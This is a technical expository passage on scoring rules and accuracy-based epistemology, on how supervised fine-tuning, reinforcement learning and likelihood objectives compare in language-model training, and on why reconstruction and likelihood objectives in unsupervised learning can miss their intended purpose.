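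The statistician Bruno de Finetti had earlier given a similar argument, along with one about betting. In the betting argument, someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60p for one worth £1 if it doesn't, losing 20p whatever the weather. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, give conditions under which the two arguments still lead to the same requirement when another strictly proper score replaces the squared error.

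Hilary Greaves and David Wallace argued in 2006 that someone who wants to minimise expected inaccuracy should update on evidence by Bayes's rule. On the mornings described above, a person who hasn't looked outside can plan to assign a probability of 50 per cent if it's cloudy and 10 per cent if it's clear. This plan has an expected squared error of 0.17, compared with 0.21 for ignoring the sky, and no other plan does better. Richard Pettigrew extended the approach to other principles, such as the one that credences should follow known chances.

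The arguments depend on the choice of score. In Levinstein's example, someone will draw one ball from an urn that holds a red, a green and a blue ball. If inaccuracy is the plain distance from the truth, credences of a third in each colour have a total error of 4/3. Credences of 0 in all three have an error of only 1, although one of the colours is certain to come up. Strictly proper scores avoid such results, and they are now the usual assumption, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*. But Levinstein doubts that the idea of accuracy alone justifies excluding the plain distance. His own justification is practical, because Schervish's theorem implies that someone who might face a decision with any threshold will value their credences by a strictly proper score.

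Another objection is that if more accuracy is better, a person should apparently accept one false belief in exchange for many true ones. Roderick Firth raised the problem in 1981. In a well-known version, an atheist scientist can get a research grant only by sincerely coming to believe in God, and the research would lead to many true beliefs. Few people think that this makes the belief reasonable as a belief, however useful it is. Selim Berker argued in 2013 that the mistake is to add up the value of beliefs about separate propositions. He compared this objection to the complaint that utilitarians sacrifice one person to benefit others.

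Greaves gave a precise case the same year. Emily is walking in a garden and plainly sees a child in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2. If she believes what she sees and sets x to 1, each comes out with probability 0.5. Her best credence about each is then 0.5, which gives an expected squared error of 0.25, or 2.5 for all ten. If she sets x to 0, her error about the first child is 1, but the other ten are sure to come out and she can be certain that they will, so her total error is 1. Under squared error, denying what she sees gives a lower expected total error whenever there are more than four children in the summerhouse.

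One reply is to accept that Emily's denial is best for accuracy, and to say that it seems irrational only because people's beliefs don't ordinarily have such effects. This reply keeps the theory simple, but it weakens the claim that the theory explains what makes beliefs reasonable, since Emily's evidence about the first child couldn't be better.

Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein reply that acts should be judged by whether they improve the world, and beliefs by how well they fit the world as it is. We should therefore compare credences while holding the world fixed, including the children in it. In any given state of the garden there is a child in front of Emily, so a credence of 1 is more accurate than a credence of 0. The usual calculation still applies to acts done to gain knowledge. Looking out of the window lowers the expected squared error about rain from 0.21 to 0.17, which is a good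 reason to look. Applying for the grant might also be sensible, but it gives the scientist no evidence for the belief.

This reply gives the intuitive answer, but it means that accuracy no longer works as utility does in decision theory, where choices are judged by their effects. It also leaves some trade-offs in place. Suppose someone moves from credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain to 0.5 in each, and it then rains. Their belief that it would rain has become less accurate, with its squared error rising from 0.16 to 0.25, and only their belief that it would not rain has improved. If Berker is right that it is illegitimate to add up gains and losses across beliefs in this way, Joyce's argument seems to be in trouble too, even though nobody's belief has affected the weather. A defender can answer that "rain" and "no rain" are two sides of one question, so adding their scores doesn't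 sacrifice one subject for another as the grant example does. That answer is less convincing for the urn, where the sum covers three colours, and it would need a principled account of which beliefs belong together.

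## Language models trained by prediction and by reward

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probabilities are a forecast of the next token when the text comes from an existing document, and a policy for choosing it when the model is writing an answer.

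During pretraining, engineers lower the network's log loss on a vast collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, they do the same on example answers to prompts. Then they often switch to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each, such as 1 for a maths solution with the right result and 0 for any other. Because engineers train the same network throughout, language models allow a direct comparison between learning by prediction and learning by reward.

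### An example answer as a reward

Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives answer y to some prompt, and r(y) for the reward. The expected reward is Σ π(y) r(y). Let ∇ stand for the slopes with respect to all the model's adjustable numbers. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ln π(y),

∇ Σ π(y) r(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ln π(y)

The right-hand side is an average over answers that the model writes, so engineers can estimate it from a sample of those answers. They then raise the log probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. This method is called policy gradient, and its simplest version is the REINFORCE algorithm.

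Supervised fine-tuning needs no samples. It has a reference answer y* and follows the slope of ln π(y*). Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Generalization of SFT* that one can still write this slope as an average over the model's own answers:

∇ln π(y*) = Σ π(y) · (1[y = y*] / π(y)) · ∇ln π(y)

The symbol 1[y = y*] is 1 for the reference answer and 0 for every other answer, so only one term of the sum remains, and π(y) cancels in that term. Supervised fine-tuning therefore has the same gradient as reinforcement learning in which the reward is 1 for the exact reference answer, divided by the model's probability of giving that answer. *GFT* (2026) derives the same result and calls supervised fine-tuning a special case of reinforcement learning.

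The identity is exact, but this "reward" isn't a utility function, because it depends on the policy as well as on the outcome. If the reference answer has a probability of 0.01, the reward for giving it is 100. Once training has raised the probability to 0.5, the reward for the same answer is 2. The expected reward is 0.01 × 100 = 1 at the start and 0.5 × 2 = 1 later. It is 1 for every policy that gives the reference answer any chance, so there is nothing to maximise. The identity holds at each step only if one holds the reward at its current value while taking the gradient. Training raises the log-probability of the reference answer, ln π(y*), which is not the expectation of any fixed reward for single answers.

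When the data contain more than one answer, the changing reward moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data. Suppose 70 per cent of documents continue a sentence with "rain" and 30 per cent with "sun", and the model gives "rain" a probability of q. The average reward is 0.7/q for "rain" and 0.3/(1 − q) for "sun". At q = 0.9 these are 0.78 and 3, so the update favours "sun". At q = 0.7 both are 1 and the model stops changing, as expected from a strictly proper score. A fixed reward of 1 for each match would push the model towards always writing "rain".

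Wu and colleagues argue that dividing by π is a defect because it makes updates too large when the model assigns the reference answer a low probability, and that this is one reason supervised fine-tuning generalises worse than reinforcement learning. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) makes the same argument and describes the variance as unbounded. But *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025), which works out the identity token by token, points out that the gradient stays bounded with respect to the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. For a single token, the slope of ln π with respect to that token's score is 1 − π, which never exceeds 1. The reward of 100 would make updates vary widely if the model had to sample the reference answer itself. Supervised fine-tuning is given the answer, so the size of the reward and its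 rarity cancel.

### Multiplying the loss by the probability

Wu and colleagues propose a remedy that changes one line of code. They multiply the loss on each token by the model's current probability for that token, and treat this factor as a constant when they compute the gradient. The gradient is then π∇ln π, which equals ∇π, so training maximises the probability of each reference token instead of its logarithm. This replaces log loss with the linear score, which rewards a forecaster for exaggerating.

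They tested this on five open models, which they trained on 100,000 maths problems with worked solutions. The table gives average accuracy (%) on five maths benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Model | Before training | Standard fine-tuning | Reweighted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
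| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

Reweighted fine-tuning also helped with programming. It raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on the HumanEval benchmark from 62.2 to 67.7, while standard fine-tuning lowered it to 54.9.

The identity probably does not explain these gains, though. The derivation concerns whole answers, so the matching remedy is to weight each answer by the probability of the whole answer. When Wu and colleagues tried this on the 1.5B model, its accuracy fell slightly, to 15.8 per cent. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For 200 tokens at 0.9 each, that is less than one in a billion, a weight so small that the model learns almost nothing. Accuracy reached 31.6 per cent only when they weighted token by token.

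The linear score explains the results better. Standard fine-tuning generally raised the model's probabilities for reference tokens. Reweighted fine-tuning pushed some towards 1 and let others fall, mostly those for commas and words such as "the" and "let". In a maths solution these are often arbitrary choices of wording, so the model loses little by not learning them. The method should do badly when the improbable token is what the model needs to learn. It did so on Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, where it lowered accuracy from 31.2 to 30.1 per cent while standard fine-tuning raised it to 36.6.

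Other papers start from the same identity but change the training differently. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that the reweighted model keeps drifting further from the original. *One-Token Rollout* (2025) treats the method as a special case of its own method, which also penalises plausible wrong tokens. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) subtracts the model's current chance of success on a question from the reward of 1. An example then counts for less if the model already does well on that question, whereas Wu and colleagues make a token count for less if the model does badly on it. Both approaches are compatible with the identity, so it doesn't determine which examples should get more weight.

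### Expected reward as the first term of the likelihood

A maths problem has many acceptable solutions, and what matters is the total probability p of reaching the right result by any of them. With a reward of 1 for success, the expected reward is p. If one could train on this success probability as one trains on labels, the usual objective would be the log likelihood, ln p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates the two through the standard series for ln(1 − u), with u = 1 − p:

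ln p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

or −Σ (1 − p)ᵏ/k for short. The first term is p − 1, which is the expected reward apart from a constant. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore maximises the first term of the likelihood and ignores the rest. When p is close to 1 the other terms hardly matter, but when p is small they make up most of the sum.

Suppose a model gets one prompt right 90 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time. Expected reward gives the slopes of the two success rates equal weight, so an extra percentage point on either prompt raises that prompt's expected reward by 0.01. Using ln p instead, where p is the success rate, divides each slope by p, so the weights become about 1.1 and 100. Going from 90 to 91 per cent then raises ln p by about 0.011, and going from 1 to 2 per cent raises it by ln 2, or about 0.69.

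Success rates near zero are also harder to change. If a single logit determines p, the slope of p with respect to that logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the easy prompt and 0.0099 for the hard one. The gradient of expected reward is therefore about nine times as large for the easy prompt. The slope of ln p is 1 − p, which is 0.1 for the easy prompt and 0.99 for the hard one, so the gradient of the log-likelihood is about ten times as large for the hard prompt.

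Engineers can't compute p exactly for a model that writes out its reasoning, because p is a sum over every possible text. MaxRL, the method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, works around this by changing one divisor in REINFORCE. Suppose the model makes 100 attempts at the hard prompt and one succeeds. REINFORCE divides the slope from the successful attempt by 100, the number of attempts, while MaxRL divides it by 1, the number of successes. With N attempts, the average of the MaxRL estimate is exactly the gradient of the first N terms of the series. Raising N therefore brings the objective itself closer to ln p, whereas more attempts normally only make the estimate of a fixed objective less noisy.

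The table shows the resulting weights for the two prompts. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each answer's reward with those of a group of answers to the same prompt and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

| Objective | Weight at p = 0.9 | Weight at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 3.3 | 10 |
| Series up to 16 terms | 1.1 | 14.9 |
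| Series up to 128 terms | 1.1 | 72.4 |
| Log likelihood | 1.1 | 100 |

Both ends of this scale are expected utilities, but of different outcomes. For expected reward, the outcome is the result of a single attempt. For log likelihood, it is the number of failures in an imagined series of independent attempts that ends with the first success. The first failure carries a penalty of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. The chance that the first k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the expected penalty is Σ (1 − p)ᵏ/k, which equals −ln p. This is 0.105 for the easy prompt and 4.6 for the hard one. Someone who will keep trying until they succeed, and who minds each further failure a little less, would therefore maximise log likelihood. The equivalence is exact, but the repeated attempts need not take place, and a user who gets only one answer may prefer the model with the higher p.

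### Testing the likelihood objective

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* begins with image classification on ImageNet, where the exact likelihood is available. REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for the right label, made no real progress from its low starting point, even with a very large number of guesses per image. MaxRL learnt from the same rare successes and, given enough guesses, closely matched the results of ordinary training on labels.

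The next test used a million mazes and a small network with about 3 million parameters. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze outperformed a standard expected-reward method with 128. Another test trained a model with 360 million parameters on a fixed set of school maths problems for up to 50 passes. The other methods peaked after about 10 passes, and MaxRL overtook them at about 30.

The largest test used Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, trained on about 50,000 maths prompts with 16 attempts at each. MaxRL's accuracy on a single attempt was similar to GRPO's or better. MaxRL more clearly improved the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, beating both GRPO and the original model in seven of eight comparisons. If a program can check answers perfectly, a model trained with MaxRL needs 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts than one trained with GRPO to reach the same success rate. GRPO made the models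 more reliable on problems they could already solve, but less likely ever to solve the others.

Likelihood needn't be the best point on the scale. In *RL2ML*, Zheng (2026) weights each prompt by 1/p^γ, so γ = 0 gives expected reward and γ = 1 gives likelihood. The hard prompt has a weight of 10 at γ = 0.5 and 10,000 at γ = 2. Zheng shows that the best γ depends on how the engineers will evaluate the model, how easily training can change its success on each prompt, and how noisy the estimates are. A model with limited training time may do better with γ below 1. All of this work assumes rewards of 0 or 1.

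Wu and colleagues and MaxRL both report better models despite making opposite adjustments, because they adjust by different probabilities. Wu and colleagues get from likelihood to expected reward by multiplying by the probability that the model gives to the wording of a reference solution. When this is low, the solution often uses a phrase the model would have put differently. MaxRL goes the other way, in effect dividing by the probability that the model solves the problem in any way. Extra weight is more useful on problems the model rarely solves than on unfamiliar wording, provided that the model sometimes succeeds.

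Whether a method counts as supervised or reinforcement learning depends partly on how it is derived. *NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a supervised method that also learns from wrong answers. If a model solves a problem 25 per cent of the time, its answers are a mixture of a distribution over right answers, with weight 0.25, and a distribution over wrong ones, with weight 0.75. Given the original model and a candidate for the distribution over right answers, one can find the distribution over wrong answers by subtraction. One can therefore fit the wrong answers by maximum likelihood too, which lowers their probability in the model being trained. With a suitable weight for each prompt, the gradient is the same as that of the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, as long as the model trains only on answers it has just written. On six maths benchmarks, a Qwen model with 7 billion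 parameters averaged 51.7 per cent with this method, 49.5 with GRPO and 48.3 with fine-tuning on right answers alone. At 32 billion parameters, the method reached 59.2, against 59.9 for DAPO, a strong reinforcement learning algorithm.

### What a model forgets

When engineers train a model for a new task, it often gets worse at others. Two studies found much less of this forgetting after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

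Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on maths, science questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare models that had learnt the new task equally well. Scores on unrelated tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning, but with supervised fine-tuning they fell as the new skill improved, most steeply in the models trained on maths.

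*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) used four Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were instruction following, multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The examples for supervised fine-tuning came from a larger Llama model. The table shows the change in percentage points on the new task and the average drop on the others.

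| Model and task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Reinforcement learning didn't always teach the new task better. Both models learnt to follow instructions better from examples. But it did far less damage.

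Both studies attribute the difference to whether the model trains on its own answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions. Two used answers the model had just written, and two used answers from elsewhere. In each pair, one method also learnt from wrong answers. The two that used the model's own answers behaved alike, even though only one learnt from wrong answers. Chen and colleagues removed GRPO's penalty for departing from the original model, which made little difference in nearly every case. They also tried plain REINFORCE, which learnt less than GRPO in most cases but forgot similarly little.

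A toy experiment in *RL's Razor* suggests a reason. A small network had to classify a handwritten digit as even or odd by outputting any digit of the same parity. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network starts with probabilities of 0.4 for "4", 0.1 for "8" and 0.5 for "9". It would get full reward if it always output "8", or if it output "4" 80 per cent of the time and "8" the rest. The KL divergence from the original probabilities is 2.3 for the first policy and 0.69 for the second. Shenfeld and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the policy gradient ends up at the always-correct policy closest to the starting point, which here is the 80–20 split. Both policies get the same reward, so the result depends on the training procedure and not on what it maximises. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples determine which distribution the network learns. When they followed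 the closest correct distribution, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

The studies disagree about how well KL divergence explains forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues call it an empirical law that the KL divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets. A curve fitted to this divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in their toy experiment and 71 per cent in their language models. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 across their models and tasks, or about 27 per cent of the variation, although they fitted a straight line and pooled very different tasks. They also compared two versions of supervised fine-tuning, which used examples from different sources, on two small models and three tasks. In four of the six comparisons, the version with the larger divergence forgot less. For example, when the smallest Llama model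 was trained on general knowledge, it lost 28.9 points on other tasks under the version with a divergence of 48, and 34.6 points under the version with a divergence of 39.

The second figure is hard to reconcile with the theory for another reason. It comes from fine-tuning on correct answers that the original model generated. These answers follow exactly the closest correct distribution, so under the theory the model should have forgotten very little. Perhaps it learnt the few sampled answers rather than the distribution they came from. Chen and colleagues prevented most of the forgetting by having the model generate new answers before each pass through the prompts, which takes much less computation than doing so at every step.

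They also simulated both methods with bell curves. Supervised fine-tuning lowers the KL divergence with the ideal policy as the true distribution, while reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model lowers it with the model being trained as the true distribution. When the model was a single bell curve, it forgot slightly less under supervised fine-tuning. When it had one curve for old knowledge and another for the new task, reinforcement learning moved the second and left the first almost unchanged. If the new task was far enough from both curves, reinforcement learning caused forgetting too.

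Reinforcement learning can also restore some of the accuracy lost during supervised fine-tuning. In the preliminary paper *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained models on a card game in which the jack, queen and king all count as 10, then tested them on a version in which they count as 11, 12 and 13. An 11-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on the changed game peaked at 17.5 per cent early in supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 9.0 per cent. Reinforcement learning raised it to 15.4 per cent, but could not restore it after much longer fine-tuning.

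### Rewards for predicting ordinary text

Language models are usually pretrained with log loss and trained with reward at a later stage. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) instead used reward to train a model on ordinary text. The model reads part of a document, writes out its reasoning and then predicts the next sentence or a missing sentence in the middle. A second model judges whether the prediction means the same as the real text, so the method needs no human labels. The reward is 1 if the meanings match and 0 if they don't.

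This stage raised Qwen3-4B's score from 31.3 to 39.4 per cent on a test of hard science questions, and from 20.6 to 27.2 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. After further reinforcement learning on maths problems, the model scored 29.9 per cent on the AIME, compared with 27.6 per cent without this stage. Llama-3.2-3B also improved on the science questions but not on general knowledge. The baseline is the model before this stage, so some of the gain may come from additional training and data rather than from the change of objective.

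The method also doesn't replace ordinary pretraining. Li and colleagues start with a pretrained model and fine-tune it on instructions before applying the method. A network with random settings would almost never write a matching sentence, so it would almost never receive a reward. The reward is also only bandit feedback, which means the model learns how its own sentence scored, even though the document contains the whole correct sentence. The best policy is again to always predict the most likely continuation. However, the model does gain feedback on its reasoning, which the documents don't contain.

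*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies why the usual order of the training stages works. The task is to multiply 50 numbers, each 1 or −1. A quarter of the training examples show every intermediate product, and the rest give only the final answer. A network quickly learns to multiply step by step, but giving the answer directly is extremely hard. After pretraining, it writes out the steps 25 per cent of the time and gets those answers right. It guesses the other 75 per cent of the time and is right on half of those, so its overall accuracy is 62.5 per cent. If it always picks the most probable next token, it gives the short answer and does no better than chance, even after training on nearly 13 million examples.

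Writing the steps a quarter of the time is nearly the best forecast the network can make, because a quarter of the examples contain them. Log loss gives the network no reason to write them more often, but a reward for correct answers does. Out of every 100 answers the network gives, 62.5 are correct on average, and 25 of those, or 40 per cent, contain the steps. If the network trains on its correct answers until it writes the steps 40 per cent of the time, repeating the process raises the share to 57 per cent and then 73. The odds of writing the steps double each round, so the network soon writes them nearly always and gets the answer right.

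Tsilivis and colleagues proved for a simplified model that training by prediction and then by reward learns this task efficiently unless step-by-step examples are extremely rare. They also proved that prediction alone fails if these examples make up less than a third of the data and the model always outputs the most probable token. They saw similar behaviour when they fine-tuned Llama models with 8 billion parameters on mixtures of short and long maths solutions. In some runs that switched to reward too early, the answers grew longer but the network still couldn't solve the task, because it hadn't yet learnt the steps from the examples.

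## Unsupervised learning and the choice of what to maximise

In unsupervised learning, the last item on Towell's list, utility means how well a model reconstructs the data or how probable it makes them. A program can maximise either quantity, so the claim about problems holds. But people usually maximise these quantities to get something else, such as a useful summary, realistic pictures or a network that learns later tasks quickly, and the highest-scoring solution may serve these purposes badly.

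### Reconstruction

Suppose a house has one thermometer upstairs and one downstairs, and the owner wants to store one number a day instead of two. Principal component analysis (PCA), a method from 1901, draws a straight line through the average of the data and stores each day's position along it. It then reconstructs each day's pair of readings as the nearest point on the line. The table shows four days, with readings in degrees above or below average.

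| Day | Upstairs | Downstairs | Stored number | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2, 2 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −2.83 | −2, −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

PCA chooses the line with the lowest total squared error. For a line at an angle θ to the upstairs axis, the total is 10 − 6 sin 2θ. This is 10 if the owner stores only the upstairs reading (θ = 0°) and falls to its minimum of 4 at 45°, the line in the table. By Pythagoras's theorem, a day's squared distance from the average is its squared position along the line plus its squared error. That distance is the same for every line, so the line with the lowest error is also the one along which the data vary most, and one can describe PCA as maximising variance.

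Suppose that the heating failed downstairs on day 3 and upstairs on day 4. The stored number is 0 on both days, so the owner can't use it to work out which floor has the fault. Storing only the upstairs reading would more than double the error, but that reading is different on all four days. The best line also depends on the units. If the upstairs thermometer recorded tenths of a degree, its readings would be ten times as large, and the best line would lie within 4° of the upstairs axis.

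An owner who stores two numbers a day can get an error of zero by copying the readings. The same can happen in an autoencoder, a neural network that turns each input into a code and then reconstructs the input from that code. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, point out that a code identical to the input contains all the information, but that we "arguably have not done anything meaningful with the data". A code is usually useful because of some restriction, such as a limit on its size, and reconstruction error doesn't determine what the restriction should be.

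### Likelihood and realistic samples

A generative model assigns a probability to every possible piece of data and can produce new samples. Its log likelihood is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual data, and its log loss is minus that number. Squared error is a special case of log loss. If the model puts a bell curve with fixed standard deviation σ around each reconstruction, the log likelihood is minus the squared error divided by 2σ², apart from a constant.

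Log loss is strictly proper, so the true distribution has the highest expected log likelihood. Other objectives also have their optimum at the true distribution, but when no available model matches it, the best model can differ between objectives. Suppose half of all pictures show cats and half show dogs, and an engineer has to choose between two models.

| Model | Cats | Dogs | Nonsense | KL divergence | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
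|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| B | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0% | 3.91 | 0.22 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the true distribution and the model's, then takes the mean of their KL divergences from that average. Lower is better for both measures. Model A has the higher likelihood, although most of its samples are nonsense. Model B has the lower Jensen–Shannon divergence, although it almost never produces a dog.

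In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) showed the same effect by fitting one bell curve to data with several clusters. Maximising likelihood gave a wide curve that covered all the clusters and much of the empty space between them. Minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence gave a curve that fitted one cluster and ignored other parts of the data. They note that a program that compresses pictures must give every plausible picture enough probability, while one that repairs a damaged picture may need only one plausible result.

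Likelihood can also be high when nearly all samples are bad. For example, a model could draw 1 per cent of its samples from a good model p and the other 99 per cent from random noise. It would give every picture at least a hundredth of the probability that p gives it, so its log likelihood would be lower by at most ln 100, or about 4.61. For colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, the log likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands, so this model would score almost as well as p despite the noise.

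The noise ruins the mixture for anyone who wants new pictures, but it may barely affect how the mixture classifies real photographs. If p gives a photograph e²⁰ times as much probability as q does, the chance that the photograph came from the noise part is about 99/e²⁰, or 2 in 10 million, so the mixture classifies it almost exactly as p would. Theis and colleagues conclude that engineers should evaluate a generative model directly on its intended application. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) repeats the argument about noise and proposes measuring errors sample by sample.

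Good samples don't guarantee a high likelihood either. A program that stores its training pictures and replays them produces perfect samples, but gives new pictures very little probability. If the 99 per cent consists of such stored pictures instead of noise, the mixture produces convincing samples and its log-likelihood still falls by at most 4.61. Nearly any model can therefore be made to produce realistic samples with almost no loss in log-likelihood, without learning anything more about pictures.

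When researchers at the time couldn't calculate a model's likelihood, they often drew samples from the model, put a small bell curve around each and calculated the likelihood of test data under the resulting mixture instead. By this measure, real images of handwritten digits scored 243, while a simple model built from cluster centres scored 313. The measure is therefore not a proper score, and maximising it would have moved a model away from the data.

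### Codes that carry no information

Variational autoencoders combine reconstruction with likelihood. The model draws a code z from a fixed or learned distribution m(z), and the decoder gives each possible data item x a probability d(x|z). The likelihood of x is the sum of m(z)d(x|z) over all possible codes, which is usually too many to add up. Engineers therefore add an encoder that proposes likely codes for each x, with probabilities e(z|x), and maximise a lower bound:

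ln p(x) ≥ Σ e(z|x) ln d(x|z) − KL(e(z|x) ‖ m(z))

The two sides differ by the KL divergence of the encoder's distribution from the correct distribution of codes given x. This divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is a lower bound.

Alemi and colleagues split the bound into two terms. The distortion D is the average log loss of the decoder's reconstructions, and the rate R is the average of the KL term in the formula. The average bound is −(D + R), so a model can raise one term and lower the other by the same amount without changing the average bound.

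A coin toss shows this. Let x be heads or tails with equal probability, and let the code z be one binary digit, with m(z) assigning equal probability to 0 and 1.

| Encoder | Distortion | Rate | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the result into the code | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 |
| Copies it correctly 90% of the time | 0.325 | 0.368 | −0.693 |
| Picks the code at random | 0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |

In each row, the decoder makes the best possible use of the code, and the rate equals the information the code contains about the toss. The first code records the toss completely and the last records nothing about it, yet all three bounds equal the true log likelihood, −ln 2, which is the highest score any model could achieve.

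In one of Alemi and colleagues' experiments, the data came from a hidden two-way choice with odds of 70 to 30, plus noise. A useful code would have recovered the choice, which shared 0.5 nats of information with the data (a nat is the unit of information when using natural logarithms). Training on the bound reproduced the data distribution almost perfectly, but with a rate of only 0.0002 nats. When the researchers instead set a target rate of 0.5 nats and minimised distortion, the same kind of model reached 0.4999 nats, and its codes fell into two groups of about 70 and 30 per cent. They had to choose the target themselves because maximising the bound did not determine the rate.

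They also trained four versions of one architecture on handwritten digits, with D + βR as the loss. A β below 1 reduces the penalty for information in the code.

| β | Rate | Distortion | Bound | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | −80.6 | unrelated to the input, such as a 3 for an 8 |
| 1.00 | 6.2 | 74.1 | −80.3 | same digit and stroke width, different details |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | −128 | same digit in the same style |
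| 0.10 | 156 | 4.8 | −161 | almost exact |

The first two have nearly the same bound, though only the second has a code that carries any information about the digit. Across 209 runs with 12 architectures, the best bound was −80.2, from a model with a rate of zero. Someone who wanted useful codes and chose the model with the highest bound would have got codes with no information about the image.

Changing β doesn't always solve the problem. With the coin toss, any β below 1 makes exact copying best, and any β above 1 makes the random code best. No β makes the 90 per cent code the only optimum, so a user who wants that much information has to specify the amount directly.

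### Factors that the data cannot identify

Some users want the code to be disentangled, meaning that each number in it stands for one meaningful property of a picture, such as an object's size. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that it is impossible to identify such a code from data alone.

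Suppose pictures of a disc vary in size a and brightness b, which are independent and follow the same standard bell curve. One model's code is (a, b). Another's is

u = (a + b)/√2, v = (a − b)/√2

These two numbers are also independent and follow the same bell curve, but a change in size alone changes both of them. The second model's decoder can recover a and b before it draws the disc, so both models produce the same pictures with the same probabilities. Even unlimited data therefore can't show which code is the disentangled one.

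This example relies on a symmetry of bell curves, but the theorem covers any independent factors with a probability density. For any such factors, there are infinitely many codes in which every number depends on every factor and the data look the same. The theorem doesn't rule out recovering the factors with extra assumptions about the models and the data, but the user has to supply them.

Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images with known factors. They used six methods, each of which adds a term to the variational objective to encourage disentanglement. They also varied the weight of this term and the random starting values, and these seemed to matter more than the method. The researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the factors.

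The added terms mostly reduced correlations among the numbers in codes sampled from the encoder, as their designers intended. But users normally take the average code for each picture, and for all but one of the methods, correlations among the numbers in those average codes generally grew as the added term got more weight. Better disentanglement also didn't seem to help models learn later tasks from fewer examples. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree, so even with labels it is unclear what to maximise.

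### Equal loss and unequal usefulness

Pretraining a language model also uses data without labels. Engineers compare these models by their log loss on text held back from training, since models with a lower loss usually do better on later tasks. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested whether the loss alone determines how well a model does on those tasks.

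They generated artificial text from known rules, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss, and trained models to fill in missing tokens until they almost reached it. Models with practically the same loss still differed in how well they learnt later tasks:

- Accuracy on later tasks kept rising when training continued after the loss had levelled off.
- Larger models did better than smaller ones.
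- Models did worse if the researchers had added a second objective designed to spoil their later performance.

Liu and colleagues also considered a lookup table that represents each text by the exact probabilities of its missing tokens. This table has the lowest possible loss, but a simple classifier did better with a trained network's internal features than with these probabilities.

With the 20-pixel images, the training loss didn't determine the classifier because there were too few examples. Here the researchers could generate as much text as they liked, so even the expected loss on new data, which training is meant to lower, doesn't determine how useful the network will be.

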